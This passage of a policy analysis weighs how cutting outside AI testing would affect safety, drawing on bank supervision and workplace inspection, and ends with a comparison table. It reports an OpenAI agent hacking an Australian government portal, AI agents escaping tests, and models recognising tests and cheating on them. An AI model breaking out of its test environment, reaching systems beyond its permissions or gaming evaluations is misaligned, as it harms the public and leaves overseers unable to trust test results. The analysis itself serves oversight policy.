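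Evidence on product inspection would therefore overstate how much a cut in release testing affects harm inside the company. But if the developer took those staff from monitoring, such harm could increase greatly. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and real-time alarms, and it is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). In the week before its October hearing in Australia, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Though only one case, this suggests that the long delay over Medicare was avoidable.

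### What a developer loses after a bad finding

Supervisors can close a bank, and Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. Penalties for AI developers are less certain. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that, after the Medicare breach, Australian government sources told the broadcaster ABC that OpenAI had probably not broken Australian law. The government plans to pass new rules in early 2027 and wants tougher sanctions for developers whose agents cause harm.

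California wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI pay for violations. Its case rests on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so a court will have to decide how they apply to an AI agent that escapes from a test. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* also reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That investment could make state officials reluctant to seek a ruinous penalty, though it didn't stop them from suing.

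A bad test result can hurt a company even without a regulator. In September, OpenAI held back a version of Astra that had failed its safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. But several governments were scrutinising the company at the time, so we can't tell whether it would have held the model back because of the test result alone.

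Developers also have some control over which findings become public. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed escapes by AI agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $10 million in lost business and legal fees, while hiding it costs $100 million if an outsider exposes it. A developer that considered only money would report the incident only if the chance of exposure was above 10%. Cutting the number of outside investigators could push the chance below that.

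Disclosing problems can also hurt a developer. California attributes its figure of 80 to OpenAI's admission, and other developers may decide to count less carefully. American workplace regulators faced a similar problem with injury logs, and reported injuries rose sharply after the regulators fined companies for keeping poor records. OpenAI published six reports of concerning behaviour in September, along with a framework for disclosing more, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). The company says it would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

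The savings banks took more risks within a year of losing their supervisors. That evidence probably overstates how much worse an AI developer would behave today after losing its outside evaluators, because they have less power over the developer than supervisors had over the banks. This is the least certain of the comparisons. Lawsuits and new laws could soon make a bad finding much more expensive for the developer, and cutting outside evaluation would then remove more deterrence.

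### Which way the evidence errs

Poor visibility probably matters most, because quick repairs, staged release and penalties all depend on someone noticing the harm. Models' ability to recognise tests comes next, because it reduces the value of the tests developers can most easily buy more of. The table gives the likely direction of the difference for each channel through which a cut could affect safety. "Understates" means that a cut in AI testing would probably do more harm than the older evidence suggests.

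| Channel | Evidence elsewhere | What changes in AI | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing harm | Injury claims and bank failures leave independent records | Victims and developers can both miss an incident for weeks | Understates; fairly confident |
| Finding defects | Each extra week of software testing finds less | Models can recognise tests, and cheating makes results hard to score | Overstates for routine tests, understates for work on realism; moderately confident |
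| Repairing defects | Quick fixes can make up for shorter testing | Developers can correct hosted models at once but can't recall weights | Overstates for obvious faults in hosted models, understates for released weights; fairly confident |
| Reach of a defect | An inspection protects one workplace | Every user has the same defect | Understates; fairly confident |
| Harm before release | Inspectors mostly check products or workplaces in use | Agents can do damage during training and internal tests | Overstates for release testing, may understate for monitoring; moderately confident |
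| Deterrence | Savings banks took more risks without supervisors | Penalties are uncertain and developers control much of the evidence | Overstates for now; not confident |
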